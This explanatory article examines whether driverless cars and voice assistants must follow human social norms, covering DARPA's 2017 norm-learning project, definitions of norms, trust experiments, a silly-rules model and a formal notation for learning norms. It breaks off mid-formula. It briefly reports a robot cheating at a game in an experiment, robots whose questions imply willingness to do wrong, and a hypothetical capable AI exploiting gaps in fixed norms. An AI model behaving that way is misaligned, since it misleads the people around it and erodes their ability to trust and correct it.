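# Social norms for driverless cars and voice assistants: must machines that live among people obey the same norms?

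## What are social norms, and who said that machines must obey them?

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that most members of a community follow, and expect one another to follow, in a given context. People lower their voices in a library, take turns where two lanes of traffic merge and stand in line for coffee, usually without being told to. Machines now drive, speak and move about in the same places, which raises the question of whether they must follow the same rules. The US military's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), answered bluntly in a news release of 31 May 2017.

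DARPA's *Teaching Robots “Manners”* (2017) gives the example of a phone that rings in a quiet library. The person who gets the call hurries to silence the phone, whispers into it and goes outside before talking in a normal voice. DARPA observed that an AI phone-answering system of 2017 would do none of this unprompted. Reza Ghanadan, the DARPA programme manager, concluded that if people are to get along as closely as they imagine with future robots, driverless cars and the virtual assistants in their phones and homes, "those assistants are going to have to obey the same norms we do".

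That is a programme manager's opinion, and a conditional one. The psychologist Bertram Malle led the project that DARPA was announcing, at Brown University with colleagues at Tufts University. The project had different aims: to define norms and networks of norms formally, to study how the human mind stores and activates them, and to find ways for a machine to learn them. The team produced a model of human norms that programmers can code into a machine, and an algorithm that learns norms from human data. DARPA reported no test of whether people get on better with machines that follow norms.

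Ghanadan was also modest about the work's progress. In an interview with the defence news site C4ISRNET soon after the release, he said the machine had only the most basic norms, such as being quieter in a library or a theatre. He put fundamental research at level 1 on a scale of maturity, and said a technology needed to reach level 3 or 4 before deployment. He expected the public to first encounter the technology in assistants such as Siri or Alexa, which might use a user's calendar and location to silence a phone at the cinema except in an emergency. Malle added that nobody was using the model yet.

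The idea behind Ghanadan's sentence was Malle's and several years old. In an interview with Brown University (2014) about an earlier project under Matthias Scheutz of Tufts, Malle listed what a morally competent person needs, beginning with knowledge of the community's norms, and said that a morally competent robot would have at least some of the same capacities. Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2015), in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, then proposed that robots acting as collaborators and social partners must be able to "learn, represent, activate, and apply" norms. Ghanadan used the same four verbs in the same order in 2017. The book version of the 2015 paper credits a DARPA grant, so the agency was partly repeating ideas from researchers it had funded.

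### What makes a rule a social norm

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, Cristina Bicchieri (2014) defines a social norm as one that people prefer to follow on condition that they hold two beliefs about their group. The first, an *empirical expectation*, is that a sufficiently large part of the group conforms to the norm. The second, a *normative expectation*, is that a sufficiently large part of the group thinks people ought to conform and may punish those who do not. For example, a reader whispers in the library because she believes that the other readers whisper and that they think she should too. If the room filled with people talking loudly, she would probably stop whispering.

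She need not approve of the norm. Bicchieri describes groups in which most members dislike a norm but see everyone else following it and conclude that everyone else likes it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can keep a norm in place for a long time.

In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) give a working definition of a norm with machines in mind. A norm is "an instruction to (not) perform action A in context C", provided that enough members of the community follow it and demand that the others follow it too. They call the first condition the norm's prevalence and the second its normative demand. Demand varies in strength, which English speakers mark with phrases ranging from "suggested" to "required" and from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". The definition doesn't mention punishment, since a community might maintain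 a norm without ever having had to punish anyone.

Both accounts include nearly the same conditions, but Bicchieri's are beliefs held by individuals, who may be wrong about one another, whereas Malle and colleagues look at what the community actually does and demands. This difference matters when collecting norms for a machine, because a designer who surveys people's private opinions could miss a norm that everyone follows but dislikes.

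Malle and colleagues also hold that an agent complies with a norm only if it knows that others follow and demand the action, and tries to act accordingly for that reason. A phone that its owner has scheduled to go silent at two o'clock does not comply in this sense, even if it is in a library at that time. In the plainer sense, an agent complies if it acts as the applicable norm requires, whether or not anyone has stated the norm. The silent phone does comply in this sense, which is enough for someone reading nearby.

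Norms matter when each person would gain by ignoring them. Bicchieri shows this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by being selfish, but both end up worse off if both are selfish. Two drivers meeting where two lanes become one are in roughly this position. Each can take turns or push in, and the table ranks the results for one driver, using Bicchieri's payoffs.

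| What happens | Rank without a norm | Rank with a norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both take turns | second | best |
| I push in, the other driver gives way | best | third |
| Both push in | third | second |
| I give way, the other driver pushes in | worst | worst |

Without a norm, pushing in is the better choice whatever the other driver does. Once a norm of taking turns exists, the horns and glares that follow a breach make it a bad idea to push past a courteous driver, and taking turns becomes the best reply to taking turns. Pushing in is still the best reply to pushing in, however. The norm therefore lasts only as long as drivers expect it of each other. (A horn lowers the payoff for a person. It does nothing to a driverless car unless the designers have made it count.)

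### Law, habit and preference

A law is an explicit rule that a state has made, with stated conditions and penalties. Social norms, as Bicchieri describes them, are often unspoken, have no clear date of origin and rely on informal sanctions such as gossip, ridicule and ostracism. On the road, the speed limit is law, while letting one car in from a side street in slow traffic is a *traffic custom*, an unwritten norm among road users. In a library, a statute may forbid smoking, but whispering is a norm. Legislators can amend a statute when they choose, but nobody has an equally simple way of changing a norm, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011).

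Some rules are both social norms and laws. *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (Kelly, Westra and Setman, 2025) gives the example of which side of the road to drive on. Bicchieri would call this a convention, her word for a rule that needs only the empirical expectation. A driver who sees everyone else keeping right has every reason to do the same, and no one has to demand it. Rules that are also laws are easy for engineers because they can look them up, but no statute specifies how long a car should wait before taking its turn in a merge.

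A habit is something people would do regardless of what others do. Bicchieri's example in *The Grammar of Society* is brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does and would go on doing if the neighbours stopped. Driving the same route to work each day is also a habit. Common behaviour therefore does not prove that a norm exists. A norm can also exist where nobody sees anyone follow it. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. An observer would never have seen the Ik return a favour, but the norm of returning favours explains why they made the repairs at night.

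A norm differs from a preference in that people demand it of each other. Malle and colleagues point out that many people put milk in their coffee without requiring anyone else to, so this is a widespread preference. Getting in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people do require that of each other. In a car park, many drivers like a space near the shop door but don't think that others ought to want one. They do think that others ought to leave a space alone if someone is already waiting for it with an indicator on. A camera over the car park would show that drivers regularly do both things, but not which one they demand of each other.

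### What makes norms hard for a machine

Ghanadan said in 2017 that nobody yet knew how to make a working computer architecture process norms in a meaningful way. His reasons concern the norms themselves, not the computers of the time, so they apply to any system that has to learn norms.

There are a great many social norms. In Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015), Malle speculated that people know more norms than words in their native language. He gave no count, but suggested picking ten words from a dictionary and seeing how many norms each one brings to mind.

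Only a few norms apply at any moment, and the context decides which. Besides the place, Malle and colleagues count the time of day, the kind of event, who is present in what role, and the agent's own role as part of the context. For example, punching a man is assault in the street but allowed in a boxing ring. When Malle's group asked people which norms held in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms they named belonged to only one scene. Ghanadan said that norms also come in bundles, tied together by the contexts in which they apply, so walking into a library brings up a rule about food along with the rule about noise.

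Norms can conflict. Suppose the call in the library comes from a child's school. The person is expected to keep quiet but also to answer someone who may be in trouble, and cannot fully do both at the desk. Malle and colleagues think that an agent in this position has to compare how strongly the community demands each norm and break the weaker one. A list of rules for such an agent would therefore have to include how strongly each rule is demanded.

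Social norms also keep changing, so a machine with a fixed list of them would slowly become rude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of smoking in public without asking permission, which was once ordinary and is now unacceptable.

People do all this very fast. In *norm activation*, features of a situation bring the relevant norms to bear on what an agent does. Bicchieri thinks that people unconsciously compare a new situation with similar ones they remember, probably in a split second, and that this comparison makes particular norms stand out. DARPA's library example was already familiar in psychology. Malle and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Aarts and Dijksterhuis for the finding that the sight of a library is enough to trigger the norm of being quiet. Ghanadan argued from everyday experience that because people notice a breach of a norm almost at once, the norm must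 already have been active.

### Machines among people who did not choose them

Ghanadan spoke of getting along "closely" with machines but did not define "closely". The cases that he and DARPA chose suggest that machines coexist closely with people when they share space, conversation or right of way with people who did not choose to use them. A *bystander* is someone who is affected by a machine but is not its user. The phone in the library has one user and a roomful of bystanders, while spam filters and tax software, which DARPA mentioned as simpler problems, have hardly any bystanders.

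Ghanadan gave C4ISRNET the example of a drone that is collecting survey data and stops at a bus stop, where it seems to stare at somebody. A drone with manners, he said, would move on and come back later. Bicchieri lists "do not stare at someone you pass by" among the unwritten prohibitions that newcomers learn by trial and error. An owner who finds a machine annoying can reconfigure it or switch it off. A bystander, like the person at the bus stop, has agreed to no terms of service and cannot change the machine's settings, so has to rely on it to behave acceptably from the start.

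Driverless cars and voice assistants deal with bystanders very differently because they sense and decide different things. A car has to detect bystanders to avoid hitting them, while an assistant can do its job without detecting that a second person is in the room. A driverless car is a car whose automated system does all the driving, with no human driver responsible for it during the trip. It senses its surroundings with cameras, usually with radar, and in many designs with lidar, which measures distance by laser pulses. Many times a second, its software identifies vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians, lane markings and signals, predicts where the moving ones will be over the next few seconds, and chooses a path and a speed. Other people notice when it decides to go or yield, how large a gap it leaves and where it stops. A voice assistant is software on a phone, speaker or wearable device that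 listens and answers by speech. It typically monitors a microphone for a wake word or waits for a button press, then interprets the spoken request that follows and answers aloud. It may also draw on a calendar, a location or a list of contacts, and it may speak unasked to announce a call or a reminder. It decides whether to speak now, how loudly, through which device, and what to say where others can hear.

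## Why would a machine among people need to follow their norms?

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) calls it commonplace to assert that autonomous machines will have to follow human norms and laws. At least four arguments support the assertion. Norms let people predict one another, so a machine that ignores them is harder to coordinate with. People stop trusting machines that break norms. Breaches harm bystanders, who never agreed to the machine. And a machine that visibly ignores a norm may weaken it for everyone. Each argument needs its own evidence, and some would allow a machine to break norms as long as everyone could predict the breach.

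### Predicting one another

Malle wrote for Robohub that people learn from norms what they should do, what is supposed to happen and who is responsible for doing what. For example, a driver can guess that a stranger in the next lane will take her turn at the merge.

People have to predict the machine and the machine has to predict people, and these are different problems. To predict people, a machine has to know their norms. Malle expected that a robot with this knowledge and some ability to infer what people want and believe would predict human behaviour far better than a robot without it. But a machine can know a norm without following it. A driverless car could use the norm that drivers take turns to predict when the next car will slow down, and push in every time.

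Following people's norms is one way for a machine to be predictable to them, but it isn't the only way. A tram never lets another vehicle in out of courtesy and cannot move aside, yet pedestrians and drivers cope well because it runs on rails and always does the same thing. Similarly, when a lorry beeps while reversing, people nearby know what it is doing, even though the driver may be doing something unusual.

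If a machine has consistent but peculiar habits, the people around it have to learn them. In a city with one tram system, they only have to do this once. But if ten companies ran driverless cars, each with its own way of merging, a driver would have to recognise the make of a car before guessing what it would do next. Machines that follow social norms spare people this work, because people already know the norms.

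Malle and colleagues reason that because no human community can exist without norms, a community of people and machines will not succeed without them either. Even if that is right, the norms of a mixed community need not give machines the same duties as people. Drivers, for example, already have norms for ambulances that they don't apply to other vehicles.

### Do people stop trusting machines that break norms?

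Malle and Scheutz (2015), in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, cite experiments in which people readily blamed a robot that had violated a norm, both in imagined scenarios and in live interaction. When people blame each other, they are partly teaching, because blame gives the offender reasons not to repeat the violation. Malle and Scheutz point out that blame could regulate a robot only if the robot could learn from it.

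*What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) summarises similar findings about trust. A robot cannot betray anyone in the moral sense, but people still hold it to norms, and when it breaks them they can react much as they would to a person.

*To err is robot* (Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues, 2017), however, reported that people liked a robot better when it made mistakes. In the experiment, 45 people, mostly students with no experience of robots, talked to a small humanoid robot that a hidden researcher controlled. The robot interviewed each participant and then gave instructions for building things with LEGO, which took about twelve minutes altogether. It behaved flawlessly for 24 participants and made eight errors with the other 21. The researchers classed four of the errors as violations of social norms, in which the robot cut the participant off after two and a half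 seconds, twice fell silent for fifteen seconds, and told the participant to throw three blocks on the floor. They classed the other four as technical failures, such as repeating the word "yellow" as if stuck in a loop.

Participants rated the faulty robot's likability at 4.30 on average and the flawless one's at 3.93, on a five-point scale. The researchers found no significant difference in how intelligent or human-like the robot seemed. They had predicted the higher likability from the *pratfall effect*, a finding in psychology that people who seem very competent become more attractive after a blunder.

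The result is not strong evidence that rudeness does no harm. Likability was one of three ratings the researchers compared, and its p-value of 0.044 was just under the usual threshold of 0.05, so the difference would not have been significant after a correction for multiple tests. Every participant in the faulty group met both kinds of error, so it is impossible to tell whether the interruptions or the stuck word made the robot endearing. It is also doubtful that all four violations broke a norm in the sense of something people demand of one another. Mirnig and colleagues counted any departure from the expected course of an interaction as a violation, and a fifteen-second silence could easily pass for slow software.

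Above all, they measured liking, not trust. In the earlier experiments that Mirnig and colleagues review, the two did not always go together. Ragni and colleagues had people compete against a robot in reasoning and memory tasks. Participants enjoyed themselves more when the robot made errors, but rated it less competent and less reliable. Salem and colleagues likewise found that people rated a faulty robot less trustworthy, although its faults made no difference to how well they did their own task. In a simulated emergency studied by Robinette and colleagues, people's attitude to a guide robot became significantly less favourable after its first error, but this did not affect whether they followed it the next time.

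The clearest norm violation in that literature is cheating. Short and colleagues had a robot cheat at rock-paper-scissors by either announcing a different hand from the one it had shown or changing its hand. Participants took the false announcement for a malfunction but the changed hand for deliberate cheating. Both kinds of cheating made them engage with the robot more than fair play did, though only a game was at stake and a cheating robot is quite funny.

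Several more recent experiments have measured trust directly, but with robots that fail at a task rather than break a norm. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) describes one that used construction-style tasks. The researchers asked about trust at the start, after a success, after a scripted failure, after an apology and again after a pause for reflection. Trust rose quickly with success and dropped sharply with failure. The apology restored some trust but did not make up for poor performance, and as few as two errors made people less willing to give the robot work again.

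*Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports on robots that made deliberate mistakes while feeding people or washing them in bed. Younger adults lost trust in the washing robot at first, then regained it even though the mistakes continued. Their trust in the feeding robot fell and stayed down. Older adults' trust in the feeding robot showed no statistically significant change.

People's trust in a robot seems to depend a good deal on how often it errs and whether it admits its errors. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), 84% of participants said that they trusted the robot more when it admitted its errors. Trust scores after the experiment clustered near the top for people who had seen two errors or fewer, and shifted downwards for people who had seen five or more. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports Esterwood and Robert's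 finding that after three violations of trust, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored it. The same paper cites a meta-analysis in which trust correlated at 0.60 with a robot's reliability and at 0.45 with its warmth. If either figure reflects manners, it is the one for warmth, so manners probably matter to trust, but less than reliability does.

People therefore seem to trust a machine less when it breaks a norm repeatedly, when it doesn't acknowledge the breach, and when they lose something because of it. They may even like the machine more when the breach is brief, harmless and a little comical. The evidence is about dropped food and failed building tasks, so applying it to a phone that talks in a library is a guess, though a reasonable one.

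### People who never agreed to the machine

Malle mentions the roboticist AJung Moon's example of a delivery robot that needs the same lift as a person. The person did not order the parcel and gains nothing from its arriving promptly.

An owner may put up with an assistant that reads her messages aloud on the train because it saves her looking at a screen, but the passenger in the next seat gets the noise without the convenience. The owner is unlikely to return the product because it annoyed a stranger. This leaves a gap in the argument from trust, because a company that cares only about its customers' trust has little reason to care what bystanders think unless their complaints reach a regulator or the newspapers.

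Norms are well suited to filling this gap because they apply between strangers. Strangers in a library can demand quiet of each other without having agreed on it first. A bystander who demands quiet of a machine is asking for something she could already ask of its owner.

A machine can be predictable without meeting this demand. A delivery robot that always takes the lift first is predictable, and so is a driverless car that always stops across the pedestrian crossing. People would learn to expect the car there, but they would still have to walk round it.

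There are two complications. Bystanders already tolerate machines that break norms, such as the rubbish lorry that blocks a narrow street at seven in the morning. They tolerate it because the community wants its rubbish collected and has, in effect, given permission. So the argument requires a machine to follow the norm or else to have a public licence to break it, which a company cannot grant itself. The other complication is whose norms the bystander may insist on. Malle answers that a robot should learn the norms of its community, as a newborn does, and expects robots to have specific roles in limited settings, like a care robot in one home for the elderly. That works less well for a car that drives through several communities in an afternoon. (Some norms also harm the people they are applied to, which is an objection to following them at all.)

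### Could rule-breaking machines weaken the norm itself?

The argument about weakened norms is the most speculative of the four, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the most careful relevant model. They distinguish *important rules*, such as speed limits, which directly benefit someone else when a person follows them, from *silly rules*, which have no such direct effect. Their example of a silly rule is a dress code. If someone goes out without a head covering, others may take offence and punish her, but nobody is materially worse off.

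Despite the name, the rules need not seem silly to those who follow them. The paper describes the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, whose men spend four or more hours a day making and mending arrows. On nine hunting trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, shooting most of their game with a shotgun. The men use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. One man uses bright feathers and makes his arrows much too long, and the others mock him. A machine that learned arrow-making by watching, but copied only what makes an arrow fly, would break the norms too.

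The model is meant to explain why a group would bother with such rules. In it, a group has a fixed set of rules that everyone knows. Some members are *punishers*, who always punish a breach, and the rest never do. In each interaction, two members are chosen at random, one as the potential victim of a breach and the other as a witness. (The paper calls the witness a "bystander", which here does not mean a person affected by a machine.) A third party then decides whether to break a rule, and does so only if the witness is not a punisher. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 when the third party complies and loses 1 when he does not. If the rule is silly, the victim neither gains nor loses. Punishers lose a small amount in every interaction by signaling that they are punishers.

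Before each interaction, members may leave the group for good and receive 0 from then on. Signalling costs aside, staying pays only if more than half the members are punishers. Nobody knows the true share, so each member estimates it by counting. If a member has so far counted α punishers and β non-punishers, including some imaginary ones that represent her starting belief, her estimate is

$$p = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

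Suppose 60% of the group are punishers. A member with long experience might start with counts of 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. If the next witness is not a punisher, her estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.59 and she stays. A member whose confidence has been shaken starts with counts of 1.2 and 0.8, which also give an estimate of 0.60, but a single non-punisher lowers it to 0.40. She may then leave a group that was worth staying in.

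Silly rules help a member estimate the share of punishers because, in the model, they add interactions for her to observe without replacing any important ones. When 90% of interactions concern silly rules, she sees ten witnesses for every important interaction, and in nine of those ten cases she loses nothing if the witness turns out not to be a punisher. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if signalling doesn't reduce payoffs, a member can learn the true share of punishers at almost no risk as the proportion of silly rules approaches 100%. In the proof, she watches 1/√(1 − d) interactions before deciding, where d is the proportion that are silly. At d = 0.99 she watches 10 interactions and expects 0.1 of them to be important. At d = 0.9999 she watches 100 and expects only 0.01 to be important.

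The simulations used groups of 100 members, with 1,000 groups for each setting.

| Situation | True share of punishers | Members' confidence in their estimate | Effect of many silly rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable group | 60% | high | groups shrink and collapse more often, unless signalling is very cheap |
| False alarm | 60% | low | more groups survive, if signalling is cheap |
| Real decline | 40% | low | groups break up sooner, if signalling is cheap |

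In the false alarm, about 75% of the groups in which 90% of interactions were silly still existed after 250 time steps, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. In a real decline, breaking up sooner is better because members gain by leaving. In the stable group, silly rules only reduce payoffs. If each signal lowers a punisher's payoff by 0.02, going through ten interactions for each important one lowers it by 0.2, which is all that a victim can expect to gain from an important interaction when 60% of witnesses are punishers.

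There are no machines in this simulation. The paper leaves for future research whether a large number of driverless cars that ignored silly rules would affect human drivers in the same way as a fall in the number of such rules. Judging by the model, drivers might lose nothing if they were already confident that others enforce the rules that matter. The damage would come at a time of doubt, such as when large numbers of unfamiliar vehicles had just arrived. The effect also depends on how people interpret what they see. A driver who watches a driverless car ignore a custom, and sees nobody object, may conclude that people no longer care about the custom, or she may conclude that there is no point in hooting at a computer and learn nothing about people. The model can't show which she would conclude, because its members respond only to the presence of punishers.

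The punishers in the model also never change. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) partly answers this objection. Its simulated agents learned by trial and error, and they became better at both enforcing and following rules when some of the rules were silly. These were also software agents, not people watching machines.

Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams of the Colorado School of Mines have studied, in actual people, a more direct way for a machine to weaken a norm. Suppose a man tells a care robot to hide his mother's phone, and the robot asks which of the two phones on the table he means. The robot may be programmed not to hide either, but its question implies that it is willing. Williams (2018) reported preliminary results suggesting that people draw this conclusion from a request for clarification. Jackson and Williams (2018) argued that the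 dialogue systems of the time could therefore misrepresent a robot's ethical intentions and weaken people's own application of moral norms in that context. Preliminary data favoured both effects with Bayes factors above 1,000, meaning that the data were over a thousand times more likely if the effect existed than if it did not. However, a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of an effect, and an effect in one context doesn't show that a community would abandon a norm.

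Jackson and Williams (2019), in *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, conclude that talking robots must follow human moral norms in both what they do and what they say. Williams (2023), in *Voice in the Machine*, gives a reason to expect robots to influence people's norms: a body makes people more inclined to trust and comply, and speech makes a machine seem more human and more intelligent. A voice assistant in a phone has only speech, so its influence might be weaker. The remedy is simple in either case. Malle and colleagues suggest that a robot questioning a doubtful instruction might begin with "This goal is not among my duties", which avoids sounding like agreement.

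### Norms or values?

Another argument applies to AI in general, not just to machines in shared spaces. Many researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want, have hoped to teach machines human values. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed norms as an easier target. He argued that ordinary AI research will keep making progress on teaching systems what to do, but that catastrophe comes from a system that doesn't know what not to do, which is mostly what norms cover. For example, a cleaner knows not to break the vases even though the contract doesn't mention them.

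Shah's main evidence that machines could learn norms is that people do. Nobody can define human values satisfactorily, or even say for certain what their own are, but nearly everyone picks up the norms of the society they live in. Norms are also easier to test, because there are so many familiar examples. Researchers can also invent new ones. *Reading the Room* (2026) describes an experiment with 48 deliberately silly norms. Language models are unlikely to have met these in training, so they have to learn them from a community's behaviour. Shah thought that following norms might be enough to avoid disaster while people stayed in charge and worked out the rest, though he did not claim that it would make an AI system share human values.

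The main weakness is that people make norms for situations they have already met. No community had a norm about kitchen microphones that listen all day until such microphones existed. Shah acknowledged that powerful AI could change the world faster than people can develop norms for it. He thought that if a capable system's norms never changed, it would very likely find a harmful plan that was close to the forbidden one but that no norm ruled out. Values such as fairness and dignity cover a much wider range of actions and contexts, as Malle and colleagues note, so they give at least some guidance where no norm applies.

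One response is to have machines keep up with norms as they change. In *Alignment is social*, Hadfield (2025) argues that fixed documents are insufficient and that AI should be aligned with the processes by which societies keep deciding what is acceptable. Another response is to rely more on judgement. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, contrasts rules that "fail to anticipate every situation" with judgement that can adapt. Relying on judgement should, in principle, cope better with change, but it gives up some of what made norms attractive, because judgement is harder to check than compliance with a rule.

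### Must obey, or should be predictable?

The argument from coordination supports only the claim that a machine should be predictable. A machine can be predictable by behaving consistently and showing what it is about to do, although among strangers the easiest way is to follow the norms they already know. The experiments on trust support a different claim, that a machine should do its job reliably and admit its mistakes. They give a company a reason to avoid repeated or serious breaches of norms, but not every breach.

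The case for "must obey" rests mainly on bystanders, because being able to predict a nuisance doesn't stop it from bothering them. It covers norms that protect them from real harm or discomfort, and it allows exceptions that the community has agreed to. Only the argument about weakened norms would extend the duty to rules that benefit nobody directly, such as a dress code or a courtesy wave between drivers, and that argument has the least evidence behind it. Even Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would have a machine keep the important rules and compromise on the silly ones when following every rule would be very burdensome.

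## How can a machine represent and learn norms that change with the place?

A machine can respect bystanders' norms only if it can work out which norms apply where it is. The Brown and Tufts researchers in DARPA's project first studied which norms come to mind for people in a given place, then looked for a notation in which a program could store and revise those norms.

### How people tie norms to places

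Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues (2017), in *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems*, describe two experiments. In the *generation experiment*, 100 people recruited online each looked at photographs of four everyday scenes, from a set of eight that included a library, a boardroom and a jogging path. They had 60 seconds per photograph to type as many actions as they could that people are allowed to do there, are not allowed to do, or are supposed to do, with each type of action assigned to a different group. Of the 56 most common permissions, seven for each scene, only 5 came up in more than one scene.

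For the library, 84% named reading and 68% named studying, usually near the start of their lists. Only 32% named being quiet, and they tended to think of it late. Perhaps this is because quiet in a library is a duty, so it hardly feels like something people are allowed to do.

In the detection experiment, 360 people saw the same photographs and judged 14 actions for each. Seven were local, meaning that people had often named them for that scene, and seven were imported from other scenes. For the library, the imported actions included some that are permitted elsewhere, such as eating (from the beach), running (from the jogging path) and talking (from the restaurant). People accepted the library's local actions 99% of the time and the imported ones 43% of the time. Across all scenes, the figures were 97.2% and 66.1%. People took about 1.1 seconds on average to accept a local action.

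Norms look more tied to places in the first experiment, where people named actions themselves, than in the second, where the researchers asked about specific actions. Walking was not among the seven actions people named most often for the library, but 91% said it was allowed there when asked. The actions a place brings to mind are only a small part of what people allow there, so a robot that treated every unnamed action as forbidden would refuse to walk to the library's shelves.

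Duties also tend to be more specific to a place than prohibitions. In *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020) report the ten duties and ten prohibitions that 80 people named most often for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 duties, 70 were each listed for only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. People also named fewer prohibitions than duties and were slower to recognise them in a detection task. The researchers conclude that a robot must at least know the duties for any place it enters. One duty is enough to guide its action, whereas the list of things it should not do is endless. This is good advice for a robot nurse but less helpful for a phone, because in a library a phone mostly needs to know what not to do.

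The psychologists Henk Aarts and Ap Dijksterhuis ran the best-known experiments on libraries and quiet. In the first experiment in *The Silence of the Library*, 50 students looked at a picture of either a library or an empty railway platform for 30 seconds. Some of those who saw the library, and all of those who saw the platform, believed they would visit the place in the picture afterwards. The students then had to decide quickly whether strings of letters were real words. Those who expected to visit the library recognised words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average, compared with 568 for those who saw the library without expecting to visit it and 578 for the platform group. This result is narrower than the common summary that the sight of a library is enough to trigger the norm.

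In the second experiment, 69 students read words aloud into a microphone after seeing the same pictures. Those who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels on average, compared with 84.6 for those who had only seen its picture and 84.5 for the platform group. The drop was small, less than half the 3.2-decibel difference between the men's and women's voices. Seeing the library picture without expecting to visit had no detectable effect in either experiment.

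There is good reason to doubt the result about voices. It comes from research on *social priming*, the claim that incidental cues change how people behave. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 70 close replications of 49 such findings. Of the 18 attempts whose team included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded. None of the other 52 did, and their average effect was practically zero. The review assesses the field as a whole, so it doesn't show that the library experiment in particular would fail to replicate.

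Two follow-ups do little to settle the matter. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003) came from the same laboratory and used the word task again, so it did not measure voices. *Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008) also found that a library makes its norms more relevant to people who expect to go there. However, Scientific American reports that Stapel admitted in 2011 to inventing data. His admission doesn't show that anything is wrong with this paper, but it makes the paper weak support.

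It seems best to treat the result about quieter voices as unconfirmed. The word-recognition result is better supported in principle, because psychologists have long known that one idea speeds up the recognition of related words, and Mac Giolla and colleagues set such effects aside. Designers of machines need to know that people can look at a place and say quickly, and in broad agreement, what is allowed there. The detection experiment shows this directly, whether or not people also lower their voices automatically.

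### Writing a norm down

In the notation of Sarathy and colleagues, a norm has conditions that describe the context, an action, and a *deontic operator*. This is a logical symbol that marks the action as obligatory (**O**), forbidden (**F**) or permitted (**P**). Each norm also carries an *uncertainty interval*, a pair of numbers between 0 and 1:

$$[\alpha, \beta] :: C_1, \dots, C_n \Rightarrow \mathbf{D}(A)$$

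Here the C's are the conditions, **D** is one of the three operators and A is the action. The lower number, α, is how strongly the evidence supports the norm. The upper number, β, is how far the evidence leaves the norm possible, which is 1 minus the support for its opposite. The intervals come from Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining uncertain evidence that lets a reasoner assign part of its belief to neither the norm nor its opposite.

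The paper illustrates the notation with five norms for a library. The last two columns follow from the intervals.

| Norm | Interval | Centre | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Reading is permitted | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.875 | 0.15 |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.45 | 0.30 |

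The centre of an interval gives the best estimate of whether the norm holds, and the width shows how much evidence is missing. A centre near 1 means that the norm probably holds, as with yelling. A centre near 0 means that it probably doesn't, so this agent is fairly sure that nobody has to talk in a library. It has no firm view on whether talking is forbidden. (The paper calls the interval for the fourth norm narrow and the one for the fifth wide, but both are 0.3 wide. What separates them is the centre.)

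A single probability would lose some of this information. If a phone has never encountered a chapel and has no evidence about whether calls are allowed there, its interval is [0, 1]. If it has thousands of answers about hotel lobbies and exactly half say that calls are fine, its interval is close to [0.5, 0.5]. A probability of 0.5 would describe both cases, even though the phone should ask somebody about the chapel and would gain little by asking more about the lobby.

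The interval doesn't show how much a norm matters. If a survey established beyond doubt that readers are supposed to push in their chairs, the interval for that norm would be close to 1, even though hardly anyone minds when someone doesn't.

The arrow in the formula is also a problem, because in classical logic "if A then B" counts as true whenever A is false. On a beach, it is therefore true that "if I am in a library, I must yell". Malle and colleagues mention such defects in their 2019 paper and cite a 1963 article by the philosopher Roderick Chisholm about duties that arise only once someone has broken another duty, such as the duty to whisper if you take a call where calls are forbidden. They suggest making the operator a direct relation between an action and a context. *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, a follow-up by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, does roughly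 this by attaching both the context and the interval to the operator, so that "forbidden-in-a-library" becomes a single symbol.

### How the learning algorithm works

The algorithm finds the two numbers for each norm. It works on one group of norms at a time, all with the same context and operator, such as everything that might be permitted in a library. Its evidence comes from sources such as visitors, a librarian or a sign on the wall. Each source can give a yes, a no or nothing for each norm. Sources are weighted, so a librarian can count for more than a small child.

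1. The program gives every norm in the group the interval [0, 1], which stands for total ignorance.
2. It takes the next source and calculates, for each norm, how far that source's answers support the norm and how far they leave it possible.
3. It mixes these values with the old ones and stores the result.
4. When there are no sources left, the final belief in each norm becomes α and the final plausibility becomes β.

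For the third step the program uses two weights that add up to 1. The weight p₁ is for what it already believed, and p₂ is for the new evidence. If N is a norm and d is the new evidence, then

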